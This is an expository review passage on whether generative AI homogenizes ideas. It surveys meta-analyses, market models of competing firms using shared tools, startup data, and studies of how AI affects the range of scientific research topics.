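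The researchers also handled multiple results from one study differently. Holzner and colleagues entered each result as a separate observation, which can give too much influence to a study with many results. For example, if one study reports ten effects of 0.9 and four others report one effect of 0.2 each, the average of all 14 effects is 0.70, but the average across the five studies is 0.34. De Rooij and Biskjaer limited how much one study can dominate the average by using a three-level model, which separates differences between effects in the same study from differences between studies.

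Finally, De Rooij and Biskjaer searched for studies later, when researchers had begun to test ways of protecting variety. In Maier and colleagues' experiments, for instance, people's ideas were more varied after the assistant asked them questions than in their first attempts. Including results like this would make the average effect smaller.

### What an effect of 0.334 means

If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, d = 0.334 means that a randomly chosen assisted output has about a 59% chance of being more similar to the rest of its pool than a randomly chosen unassisted output is to the rest of its own. The chance would be 50% if AI had no effect, and it is 73% for Holzner and colleagues' estimate. The formula for these probabilities is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

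An average shift of this size could come from very different pools of ideas, and the 59% figure doesn't mean that 59% of ideas are duplicates. If the mean similarity between pairs rises from 0.20 to 0.25, every pair might have become slightly more similar without any two ideas becoming the same. Or a quarter of the people might have submitted an identical idea while everyone else's stayed as varied as before. In the second case, the 59% figure wouldn't apply because the scores wouldn't follow a bell curve.

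Estimates of the gain in quality rest on many more studies. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pooled 141 effects from 44 studies and found that people were more creative with AI than without it (g = 0.54, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.81). Non-experts gained more than experts. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses a system of AI agents that searches for studies, reads them and regularly updates the average. By October 2026 the system had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The average gain was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but this covers performance in general, including speed and accuracy as well as creativity.

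The 0.33 is measured relative to how much similarity scores vary and the 0.53 relative to how much people's performance varies, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net benefit of AI. The estimates also come from largely different studies, so they don't show that the uses of AI that help individuals most are the ones that make ideas more alike.

But there is some reason to expect this. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). When the AI alone is better, people judged only on quality may do best by submitting its answer unchanged, which would also make their answers most alike.

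### When many people use the same systems

De Rooij and Biskjaer describe the effect as "subtle in isolated instances, but consequential through widespread engagement with similar AI systems." A shared assistant shifts many people's ideas in the same direction, so adding users doesn't cancel the effect out, though it doesn't make d larger.

A small shift in the average can also greatly reduce the number of very unusual ideas. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of unassisted outputs are at least two standard deviations less similar to their pool than average. If an assistant shifts the curve 0.334 standard deviations toward greater similarity, only about 1.0% of outputs fall below the same point. In a pool of a million outputs, the number of unusual ones would drop from about 23,000 to 10,000. This calculation assumes that the whole curve shifts by the same amount. That assumption did not hold for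 the artists Zhou and Lee studied, whose most unusual subjects became more unusual even as their average novelty fell.

The effect on a population also depends on how many people use the assistant and how their work differs from everyone else's. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express this as a formula. If a share x of people use the same assistant, the diversity of the whole population is:

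D(x) = (1 − x)² × D(unassisted) + x² × D(assisted) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between)

The three D terms are the average difference between two unassisted works, between two assisted works, and between an assisted and an unassisted work. Suppose they are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. If everyone uses the assistant, diversity falls from 0.60 to 0.50. But if a third of people use it, diversity rises to 0.63, because assisted works differ more from unassisted works than unassisted works differ from each other. If the third term is 0.60 instead, diversity falls as soon as anyone adopts the assistant.

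To see which pattern occurs in practice, Nguyen and colleagues collected scientific hypotheses and very short stories, 50 per task for each way of using AI. One task was to explain why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. Diversity generally fell as the share of AI users rose, and it fell fastest when people were assumed to copy the model's answer. In several of the cases where the assistant drew on five models and a range of personas, diversity was highest when only some people used it.

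In one arrangement tested by Nguyen and colleagues, a single model supplied ideas and people wrote the final answers. Even when everyone used it, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, though the stories were slightly less varied. The result for hypotheses is surprising because Dong and Yakura found that metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. One possible reason for the difference is that Nguyen and colleagues compared embeddings of whole answers, so people's varied wording could have hidden some similarity between the ideas.

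They also tested whether they could predict the effect of a new assistant. A model based only on the share of users had an average error of 0.031 in diversity. The error fell to 0.016 when the model also included how varied the AI's own answers were, how much they differed from people's, and how strongly that way of working pulled people towards the AI's answers. The researchers simulated adoption by mixing finished works, so they couldn't observe who would choose to use AI or whether users would influence non-users.

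### Publication bias

Experiments that find no convergence may never be published. Small studies with weak results are the most likely to go unpublished, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Egger's test checks for this bias by measuring whether less precise studies report larger effects. Another method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many results are missing on one side of the average, then recalculates the average with estimated values for them included.

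De Rooij and Biskjaer concluded that publication bias doesn't explain their result. Holzner and colleagues had too few diversity results to run either test for it. Adjusting for it can change an estimate substantially. In their comparison of AI alone with people, trim-and-fill added 24 hypothetical results and moved the estimate from −0.05 to 0.36.

The two methods can also give different results. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, Egger's test showed larger effects in the smaller experiments, but trim-and-fill detected no missing results. Smaller experiments could show larger effects even if researchers had published everything. For example, people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did, and large experiments may rely on them more.

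Researchers who study diversity can also choose among several similarity measures and many embedding models after seeing the data, and report the combination with the clearest result. Neither method is designed to detect this. Preregistration, as in Dong and Yakura's experiment, reduces the risk.

### Overlapping comparisons and older models

Effects from the same study often share participants. Doshi and Hauser compared two assisted groups with the same 95 unassisted writers, so if those writers' work happened to be unusually varied, both comparisons would overstate the convergence. A three-level model allows for effects within a study to be similar but doesn't fully account for errors that come from shared participants. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore added robust variance estimation, which treats each experiment as a unit when calculating the uncertainty of the average effect.

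Treating pairs of ideas as independent can also distort a meta-analysis. Agarwal and colleagues' study had 118 participants, but a meta-analysis that used its 6,960 pairs of texts as the sample size would treat it as 59 times as large as it is. The τ² term limits how much extra weight the study would get, but the average would still look too precise. Egger's test could also give a misleading result, because it relies on the same estimates of precision.

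Neither meta-analysis is a good guide to music or other work that isn't text. Dolan reports that De Rooij and Biskjaer's review mainly covers studies of text tools. In Holzner and colleagues' full dataset, 37 of the 127 results involved GPT-4 and 25 involved GPT-3.5. The researchers say it is unclear whether the loss of diversity extends beyond GPT-4 and text.

Newer models could make the effect larger or smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were less varied than GPT-4o's, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 caused only slight convergence when they commented on essays. The average will therefore depend partly on which uses of AI researchers test. If researchers published the ideas along with their results, meta-analysts could rescore every set of ideas with the same embedding model and unit of observation, and estimate the effect separately for each way of using AI.

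## Markets: similar ideas among competing firms and buyers

Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich argued in 2010 that a company looking for a new product cares about the quality of its best idea, not the average quality of its ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues summarise one consequence as "variance is your friend", meaning that a process that produces many poor ideas and one brilliant one can be worth more than a process that produces only decent ones.

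### Searching for the best of many

Suppose the values of different people's ideas are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An assistant raises the average by 0.5, but makes half of the variance common to everyone. For example, it might lead everybody to propose a phone app, and all the apps do well if students want another app and badly if they don't. The value of one person's idea is then:

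value = 0.5 + √0.5 × C + √0.5 × e

C is the part everyone shares, while e differs from person to person. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company that picks the best idea benefits from the differences in e but not from C, which raises or lowers every idea together.

| People | Expected best idea without the assistant | Expected best idea with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
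| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |

In this example, the assistant helps small teams but hurts contests with more than about 14 people. The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the assistant raised the average by 1.0, it would be worth using even in a group of more than a thousand. The example also assumes that somebody can recognise the best idea. A company that picks at random can expect only an average idea, so it should always prefer the assistant, which raises the average.

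Similar wording doesn't imply correlated value. Two study planners with nearly identical descriptions can sell very differently if one is easier to use, and a lamp and a lunchbox can both fail because students are short of money. A company therefore can't use the similarity scores from earlier experiments to determine how much of the variance is shared. Researchers would have to take many ideas to market and check whether assisted ideas succeed and fail together more often than unassisted ones.

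### A social dilemma

A company that owns the whole pool of ideas can weigh better quality against lost variety. Competing writers or firms have less reason to, because each keeps the gain in quality while others bear part of the loss of variety. Oliver Hauser describes this as an emerging "social dilemma" in the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*. Writers whose AI-inspired stories get better ratings have an incentive to use AI more, but if they do, stories as a group may become less novel.

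Suppose two writers, Ana and Ben, sell stories to the same readers. Using an AI assistant improves a writer's story and draws readers from the other writer, but readers lose interest if both writers use the same assistant. The table gives Ana's earnings first and Ben's second.

| | Ben works alone | Ben uses the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works alone | 10, 10 | 7, 13 |
| Ana uses the assistant | 13, 7 | 8, 8 |

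Ana earns more with the assistant whether Ben uses it (8 instead of 7) or not (13 instead of 10). The same is true for Ben, so both use it and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each without it. These numbers are also invented. If two assisted stories earned 11 each, there would be no dilemma, because the better quality would more than make up for the similarity.

Suppose an editor pays each writer a bonus of 2 unless both used the assistant. If Ben uses it, Ana earns 9 by working without it and 8 by using it too, so she works without it. Together they earn 20 before the bonus, compared with 16 when both used the assistant. Any bonus above 1 is enough to make one writer give up the assistant, but not both, and each would rather be the one who keeps it. The editor also has to compare the stories with each other. A prize for originality wouldn't work if stories were judged one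 at a time, since a judge who saw only one Build-a-Breeze Castle might well have found it original.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested rewards for originality in two preregistered experiments with GPT-5 mini. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. The researchers gave half of the participants access to the model. They also promised half of the participants a bonus for being more original than others, and the rest a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

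Rewarding originality made the pitches of people who had the model more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but not significantly, and there were only 50 writers per group. People rewarded for originality still consulted the model but kept less of its text. In the median pitch, 67% of the text was traceable to the model, compared with 87% when the reward was for quality. Their writing was still less varied than that of people working alone, and its technical quality was somewhat lower.

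Only the top-ranked participants received the originality bonus, while everyone who met the quality standard could earn the other bonus. Competition for a scarce prize makes the experiment more like a market, but it may also explain part of the effect, so the result can't be attributed purely to a taste for originality.

### When two firms share a ranking

Firms can also converge when they use the same software to choose among existing options. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each want to hire one person from the same set of candidates. Each employer can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both employers the same ranking, whereas their own rankings contain independent mistakes. The employers hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available,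 and candidates accept any offer.

If both employers use the algorithm, whoever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm mistakenly ranks the best candidate third, neither employer will hire that person, although an independent ranking would have given the candidate another chance to be noticed.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a more accurate algorithm can leave two competing employers both worse off. If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the employers' own rankings, an employer whose rival uses it does better to rank the candidates independently. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where this employer would do equally well with either ranking. The rival's use of the algorithm already harms the employer at that point, because a more accurate rival who hires first leaves weaker candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly better still, each employer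 prefers it whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow every driver down.

The proof assumes that independent rankings work better than a shared one when they are equally accurate, and that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates for the other employer. Both assumptions hold for three candidates if the ranking errors follow a bell curve, but not for every kind of error. In one standard ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one example with 15 candidates, sharing works better than ranking independently. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the employers, both employers gain from using it.

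The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, with two employers and three candidates, the hires are worth about 4% less than if both employers had used their own rankings. In another, with three employers and four candidates, each employer gets an average value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Whether this holds in other models remains open.

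The same reasoning could apply to two companies that ask one chatbot which of their product ideas to develop, if only one company can profit from each idea. But in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the candidates exist before anyone ranks them, so the model doesn't cover cases where an assistant also determines which ideas people think of.

### When competitors generate ideas with the same tool

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, modelled producers who use AI to generate ideas. Each idea has a fixed value, and a producer earns less from it if others choose it too. Producers can make the tool's output more or less varied, but they can't change which ideas it is more likely to suggest than others.

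Suppose there are two ideas, worth 3 and 2, and two competing producers who split the value if they choose the same one. If each ignores the other, both will choose the idea worth 3. But a producer who expects the other to choose that idea does better with the second, earning 2 alone instead of 1.5 from sharing.

| | Chance that each producer chooses the idea worth 3 | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|
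| Each ignores the other | 100% | 3.00 |
| Each responds to the other | 80% | 3.60 |
| They maximise the total | 60% | 3.80 |

At 80%, both ideas give a producer an expected 1.8, so neither producer can gain by changing. The two would still earn more in total with more variety, because a producer who chooses the popular idea counts half its value as a gain even when the other producer would otherwise have earned it.

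Raghavan proved that this pattern holds generally in the model. Choices become more varied when there are more producers or a greater penalty for duplicates, but never more varied than the choices that would maximise the total. Competition still always achieves at least half of the best possible total.

The choice of tool can also depend on competition. Raghavan had six small language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a category that begins with a given letter. Players normally score only for unique answers, though most of the tests split the points between duplicates instead. With one player, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. As the number of players grew, Phi-3.5 became the better choice because it could produce a wider range of valid answers. In a similar test of four image generators on app icons, generators that performed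 worse on their own still attracted some users once there was enough competition.

These results give some reason to expect markets to resist homogenization, but they depend on producers being able and willing to get varied ideas. The Scattergories players varied the temperature, but changing the temperature did little to diversify GPT-4o's product ideas. If a tool never suggested the idea worth 2, both producers would choose the other idea, no matter how much the market rewarded difference. Producers also have to anticipate what their rivals will do, because a founder who discovers identical apps only at launch has already paid to build another.

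### Product launches and investment

Product Hunt, a website where founders launch software and other digital products, provides some evidence of what firms do. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches there in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. Launches rose 40% in the year after ChatGPT came out, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, launches by people working alone had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams.

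Products also became more distinctive at first. Kim and colleagues measured this by how rare a product's combination of tags was among products launched on the same day. The increase was about 4% larger for solo founders than for teams, but the gains gradually faded. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar tools may eventually draw founders toward similar products.

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes another analysis of Product Hunt in which Cheng and Gao found, by contrast, that ideas became more similar after ChatGPT's release. Across 291,314 launches, the share of distinctive ones fell from 25% to 16%, particularly in categories where AI could more easily help with ideas. The results may conflict because tags are a crude measure, since two nearly identical budgeting apps can have different tags.

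The number of distinctive products can rise even as their share falls, if total launches grow enough. Suppose 25 of every 100 launches were distinctive before ChatGPT, and the share then fell to 16%. There would be about 22 distinctive products if launches rose by 40%, and 32 if launches doubled. Kim and colleagues found that launches were approaching twice their earlier level by 2025. This calculation mixes figures from two datasets, so it shows only that growth could plausibly make up for the lower share.

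Neither result isolates the effect of brainstorming with a chatbot. ChatGPT became available to solo founders and teams at the same time, and its release created a market for products built on language models. Many founders may have launched similar writing tools because they saw the same opportunity, even if no chatbot suggested it.

Investors' decisions provide less direct evidence. Impink and Wright, in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, compared similar software startups and found that those using open generative AI tools in product development raised about 15% less funding. The gap was especially clear in competitive markets with many similar adopters. But startups that targeted broad markets and adopted the tools within six months of their release raised roughly 30% more.

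This pattern would make sense if investors pay less for products that rivals can easily copy. But startups that use AI may also need less money, for example because they hire fewer programmers. Matching startups on observable traits doesn't rule out other differences between those that use AI and those that don't. The funding comparison is based on the tools startups used, so it can't show whether their ideas resembled anyone else's.

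None of these studies follows ideas from a chatbot's suggestion to sales, or randomly gives some firms an assistant and measures how similar their products become. Product Hunt's rankings reflect votes and comments from the first day, not profits. It is therefore unknown how much money, if any, firms lose because their rivals consult the same model.

### What AI chooses for buyers

Similar products can help buyers, since firms that sell nearly the same thing have to compete on price. But buyers are worse off when firms don't offer products they would have preferred. Whether firms find it worthwhile to offer those products depends partly on how people choose, which AI may also change.

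Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, told CBS News in *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (2026) that language models predict what is most likely, and "by definition, that's average". *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when AI agents choose on people's behalf, and its results are more mixed than her comment suggests.

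The study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed, either with no information about the user or with a description of their interests. Without the description, the pages it chose were more popular than random picks from the same pairs (d = 0.21). With the description, this effect was much smaller (d = 0.08), but the chosen pages covered a narrower range of topics.

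In a second study, 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and GPT-5 mini picked the same number for each person. When the model had no information about the person, its choices were far more popular than the person's own (d = 2.20). When it had a summary of their ChatGPT history, its choices were less popular than their own (d = 0.74). Personalization therefore reversed the model's tendency to favor popular items, but it slightly reduced the variety within each person's choices on one of two measures.

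Matz and colleagues measured a film's popularity with data from outside the experiment, so an agent that chose the same obscure film for everyone would have scored well for distinctiveness. To measure homogenization among buyers, researchers would need to compare the agents' choices for different people. The agents also made the final decisions, whereas most shoppers can still ignore a recommendation.

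If many people let a generic agent shop for them, sales could concentrate on products that are already popular, and firms would have less reason to offer anything unusual. Personalized agents could do the opposite by finding the few hundred people who want a niche product. The competition in Raghavan's model encourages variety only if somebody buys the less popular idea.

### More entrants and private knowledge

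Markets could plausibly lose little variety, or even gain some. The growth in launches on Product Hunt suggests that AI lets people try ideas they couldn't have developed before. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied registrations of more than 12.8 million new firms in China and found a similar pattern, with a substantial rise in new businesses after ChatGPT's launch. In places with a stronger AI presence, new firms also had fewer shareholders, smaller executive teams and less experienced founders.

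More entrants don't guarantee more good ideas. On Product Hunt, the share of solo launches with no update within a year rose from 95.1% before ChatGPT to 97% after. Teams' share of all launches fell by two percentage points, but their share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%. Kim and colleagues think this is because team members bring different knowledge and experience. Still, a market can benefit from thousands of cheap experiments even if only a few succeed.

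Firms can also give an assistant information their rivals don't have. A camera maker, for example, can put its customer complaints, sales records and failed prototypes into its prompts. Raghavan leaves this out of his model by assuming that everyone asks for the same thing, but he acknowledges that detailed prompts or personal information could produce meaningfully different answers. The experiments with GPT-4o support his point, since its ideas were nearly as varied as the students' when it worked on problems that students had identified.

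Private knowledge protects variety only if firms use it before settling on an idea. An established company that types only "ideas for a new camera" into a chatbot gets no benefit from its records. New founders have fewer records to draw on, and the Chinese data suggest that the people AI brings into business are often the least experienced. The firms that add most to the number of products may therefore be the most likely to depend on a chatbot's usual suggestions.

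## Science: the range of questions researchers pursue

Scientists face a dilemma similar to that of competing writers. A scientist who uses an AI tool to publish more papers gets the credit, but the whole field loses if its members all end up studying the same questions. One unusual hypothesis can be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones, as in a company's search for its best product idea.

"AI" in science includes chatbots and programs that classify X-rays or predict protein shapes. Only chatbots suggest ideas in the way the brainstorming experiments tested, so research on scientists who use AI of any kind is at best indirect evidence about brainstorming.

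### AI methods and the spread of topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to detect AI use from titles and abstracts, which identified 310,957 papers (0.75%). Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

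To compare the range of topics, the researchers converted papers to embeddings and drew batches of AI papers and other papers from each field. They measured how far each batch reached from its average, c, to its most distant paper:

knowledge extent = the largest value of |p − c| for any paper p in the batch

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers. One very unusual paper can determine a batch's extent, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics.

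The comparison is between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't establish that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that use electron microscopes probably also cover less ground than papers that don't, but few people would conclude that microscopes have narrowed science. The total range shrinks only if scientists leave other topics for those that suit AI. Hao and colleagues give a plausible reason why they might, since AI research clusters where data are plentiful and brings large career rewards. But so few papers use AI that any such shift has probably affected only a small part of science so far.

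Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics. Two groups working on the same topic could easily do nearly the same study without noticing. However, the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper.

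Most of these findings concern older methods, such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks for analysing images. LLMs were also among the more common methods, and early data from the chatbot era fit the same pattern. But a geologist who trains a network on satellite images is using it to analyse data, not asking it what to study. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe seems to come from where data are available, rather than from thousands of people receiving the same suggestion.

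### Papers written with chatbots

A study of more than 400,000 articles in Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, concerns chatbots more directly. According to 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, researchers each published more articles after ChatGPT's release, and the articles became more alike in content and style. The change in style is unsurprising, since Sourati and colleagues found that LLMs make writing more uniform while keeping its content. The change in content matters more here, but it is hard to attribute to chatbots, because all researchers got access to ChatGPT at once and the data don't show who used it. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a similar comparison. ChatGPT's release also made language models a popular research subject, which would make articles more alike even if nobody had asked a chatbot for ideas.

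In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024 and looked for signs of LLM use in individual authors' abstracts. After an author's first abstract that appeared to involve an LLM, their output rose relative to that of similar authors, by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

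Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that dating adoption from an author's first flagged paper can by itself produce a rise in output. The month before that paper has no flagged papers by definition, and authors are most likely to have none in months when they post little. Output therefore tends to look low just before "adoption" and to recover afterwards, even if the LLM made no difference. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that this problem is real, but they still find higher output in four tests designed to avoid it. One cautious test gives a rise of about 7%, while a simple before-and-after comparison gives 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector is. The team doesn't claim that LLMs caused the rise.

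The same authors' references became more varied in some ways after they appeared to adopt LLMs. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and no more famous. In a related test, after Microsoft launched a GPT-4 chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to people who came from Google. These results count against the fear that chatbots would send everyone to the same well-known papers, but scientists can read more widely and still ask the same questions as each other.

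*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the range of topics hasn't narrowed. The study followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

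Zheng and colleagues found that papers in the major fields became more evenly spread over some 3,000 topics, and that scientists who published outside their own field went to a wider mix of other fields. They checked this because biologists, for example, would have become more alike as a group if they had all taken up the same branch of engineering. Topic labels are coarse, however, and scientists could still be asking the same kinds of question about different topics.

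It is also unclear how much LLMs contributed. Scientists whose papers showed stronger signs of AI writing explored more fields, but they had already done so before 2023, and the gap then widened. LLMs may have made it easier to enter unfamiliar fields, or adventurous scientists may be quicker to try new tools.

### More papers

The number of papers has grown. In the social and behavioural sciences, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates that authors who wrote with AI raised their output by about 12% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. I, Science's *AI is writing more in science* reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen by more than 40% since ChatGPT's release. arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, and from 1 October it limited each submitter to two new papers a month. It said it did so because a growing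 number of papers were thin, fragmented or written by machines.

None of these figures measures diversity. A researcher can produce five papers by splitting one project into thin pieces or by studying five neglected problems. Only the second widens the range of questions, but both add five papers to the count, and arXiv's limit applies equally to both.

Volume can still affect which ideas get noticed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of LLM use, but a worse chance among papers with them. Reviewers can therefore no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, and the researchers warn that reviewers may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions instead. That would make it harder for an unusual idea from an unknown scientist to get noticed, even if as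 many scientists had unusual ideas as before.

### Research ideas from a language model

Studies of published papers can't separate what a model suggests from what scientists do with it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested the suggestions directly. They asked 49 language technology researchers for one project idea each, on topics such as reducing bias in language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. An LLM then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing their source.

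The reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The researchers probably weren't offering their best work. Most had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in only the top 43% of their past ideas.

The AI's ideas were also very repetitive. The system wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 had a similarity below 0.8 to every earlier idea. Its prompt had even listed the titles of its previous ideas and included an instruction to avoid repetition. The number of distinct ideas had levelled off by the end, so generating thousands more would have added few. There is no equivalent set of 4,000 human ideas, and people would presumably repeat themselves too on such narrow topics. The reviewers saw only the ideas the system ranked highest, so the novelty scores don't reflect the AI's repetition.

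A novel idea is also of limited use if it doesn't work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

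| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The AI ideas had looked better before they were tested than they turned out to be, and people have to choose among a chatbot's ideas at that early stage. If everyone in a field chose ideas this way, the field could lose variety without getting better research.

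Newer models may produce better ideas, but they still seem to favour certain kinds. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. Depending on the model, between 47% and 64% of the ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the published papers. The published papers more often had other aims, such as explaining a puzzling result or testing where a method fails.

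The task probably explains part of this difference. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages them to connect things, while the human authors had no such instruction. But the models kept making the same kind of proposal even though they received different papers each time. Giving each scientist's chatbot different papers might therefore vary the topics it suggests more than the type of research.

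### How a field can settle too early

A field can lose a good idea even after someone has thought of it. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simple model to show how. Scientists choose between a familiar method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever method seems better, updates their beliefs from the results and chooses again. Anyone who comes to think the new method is worse stops testing it. If everyone stops, the group gets no more evidence about it and keeps the old method for good.

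Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients. The new one cures either 60% or 40%, and three laboratories each think there is a 60% chance that it is the better one. It really does cure 60%. Each laboratory tries it on ten patients, and the early results are unlucky:

| Laboratory | Patients cured | Belief in the new treatment from its own results | Belief after all three share results |
|---|---|---|---|
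| A | 3 | 23% | 40% |
| B | 5 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 6 | 77% | 40% |

The odds that the new treatment is better rise by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4) with each cure and fall by the same factor with each failure. If the laboratories share their results at once, they see 14 cures and 16 failures, and all three give up on the better treatment. If they don't, only A gives up. B and C keep testing, and their later results can lead A to return to it.

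With these numbers, the chance that all three laboratories give up after the first round is about 10% if they share their results and 0.5% if they don't. But sharing also has benefits. A laboratory on its own has a 17% chance of wrongly giving up after its first ten patients, and it won't discover the mistake unless it hears from the others. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner but were wrong more often than groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours.

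Zollman later used research on stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954 a large study of stomach tissue found no bacteria, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s, which turned out to be right for most ulcers.

The danger depends heavily on the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, found that sharing does harm mainly when the problem is hard to learn about, because the group is small, each trial is small or the two methods are nearly equal. In the example above, if each laboratory treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that all three would give up after sharing their first-round results would fall from 10% to less than 0.1%.

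Chatbots could have an effect similar to immediate sharing. If scientists all asked the same chatbot which method looked more promising, they would get much the same reading of the early evidence and might all drop the better method at once. This is only an analogy, since the model doesn't include a chatbot. The model also starts with two known methods, so it can't show whether anyone would think of a third.

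### Monocultures and breakthroughs

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn of two kinds of scientific monoculture. In one, questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the rest. In the other, AI replaces people with different backgrounds and points of view, for example when researchers have an LLM answer surveys in place of human participants. Scientists might then believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those their tools can test.

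That last step makes the warning more serious, because a field that doesn't notice what it is missing has no reason to look for it. Hao and colleagues' finding that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful fits the first kind of monoculture. James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, has also warned that fields could converge too early on established ways of thinking. But Messeri and Crockett describe a risk without measuring how far it has occurred, and Zheng and colleagues' data show no sign of it in biomedicine up to 2025.

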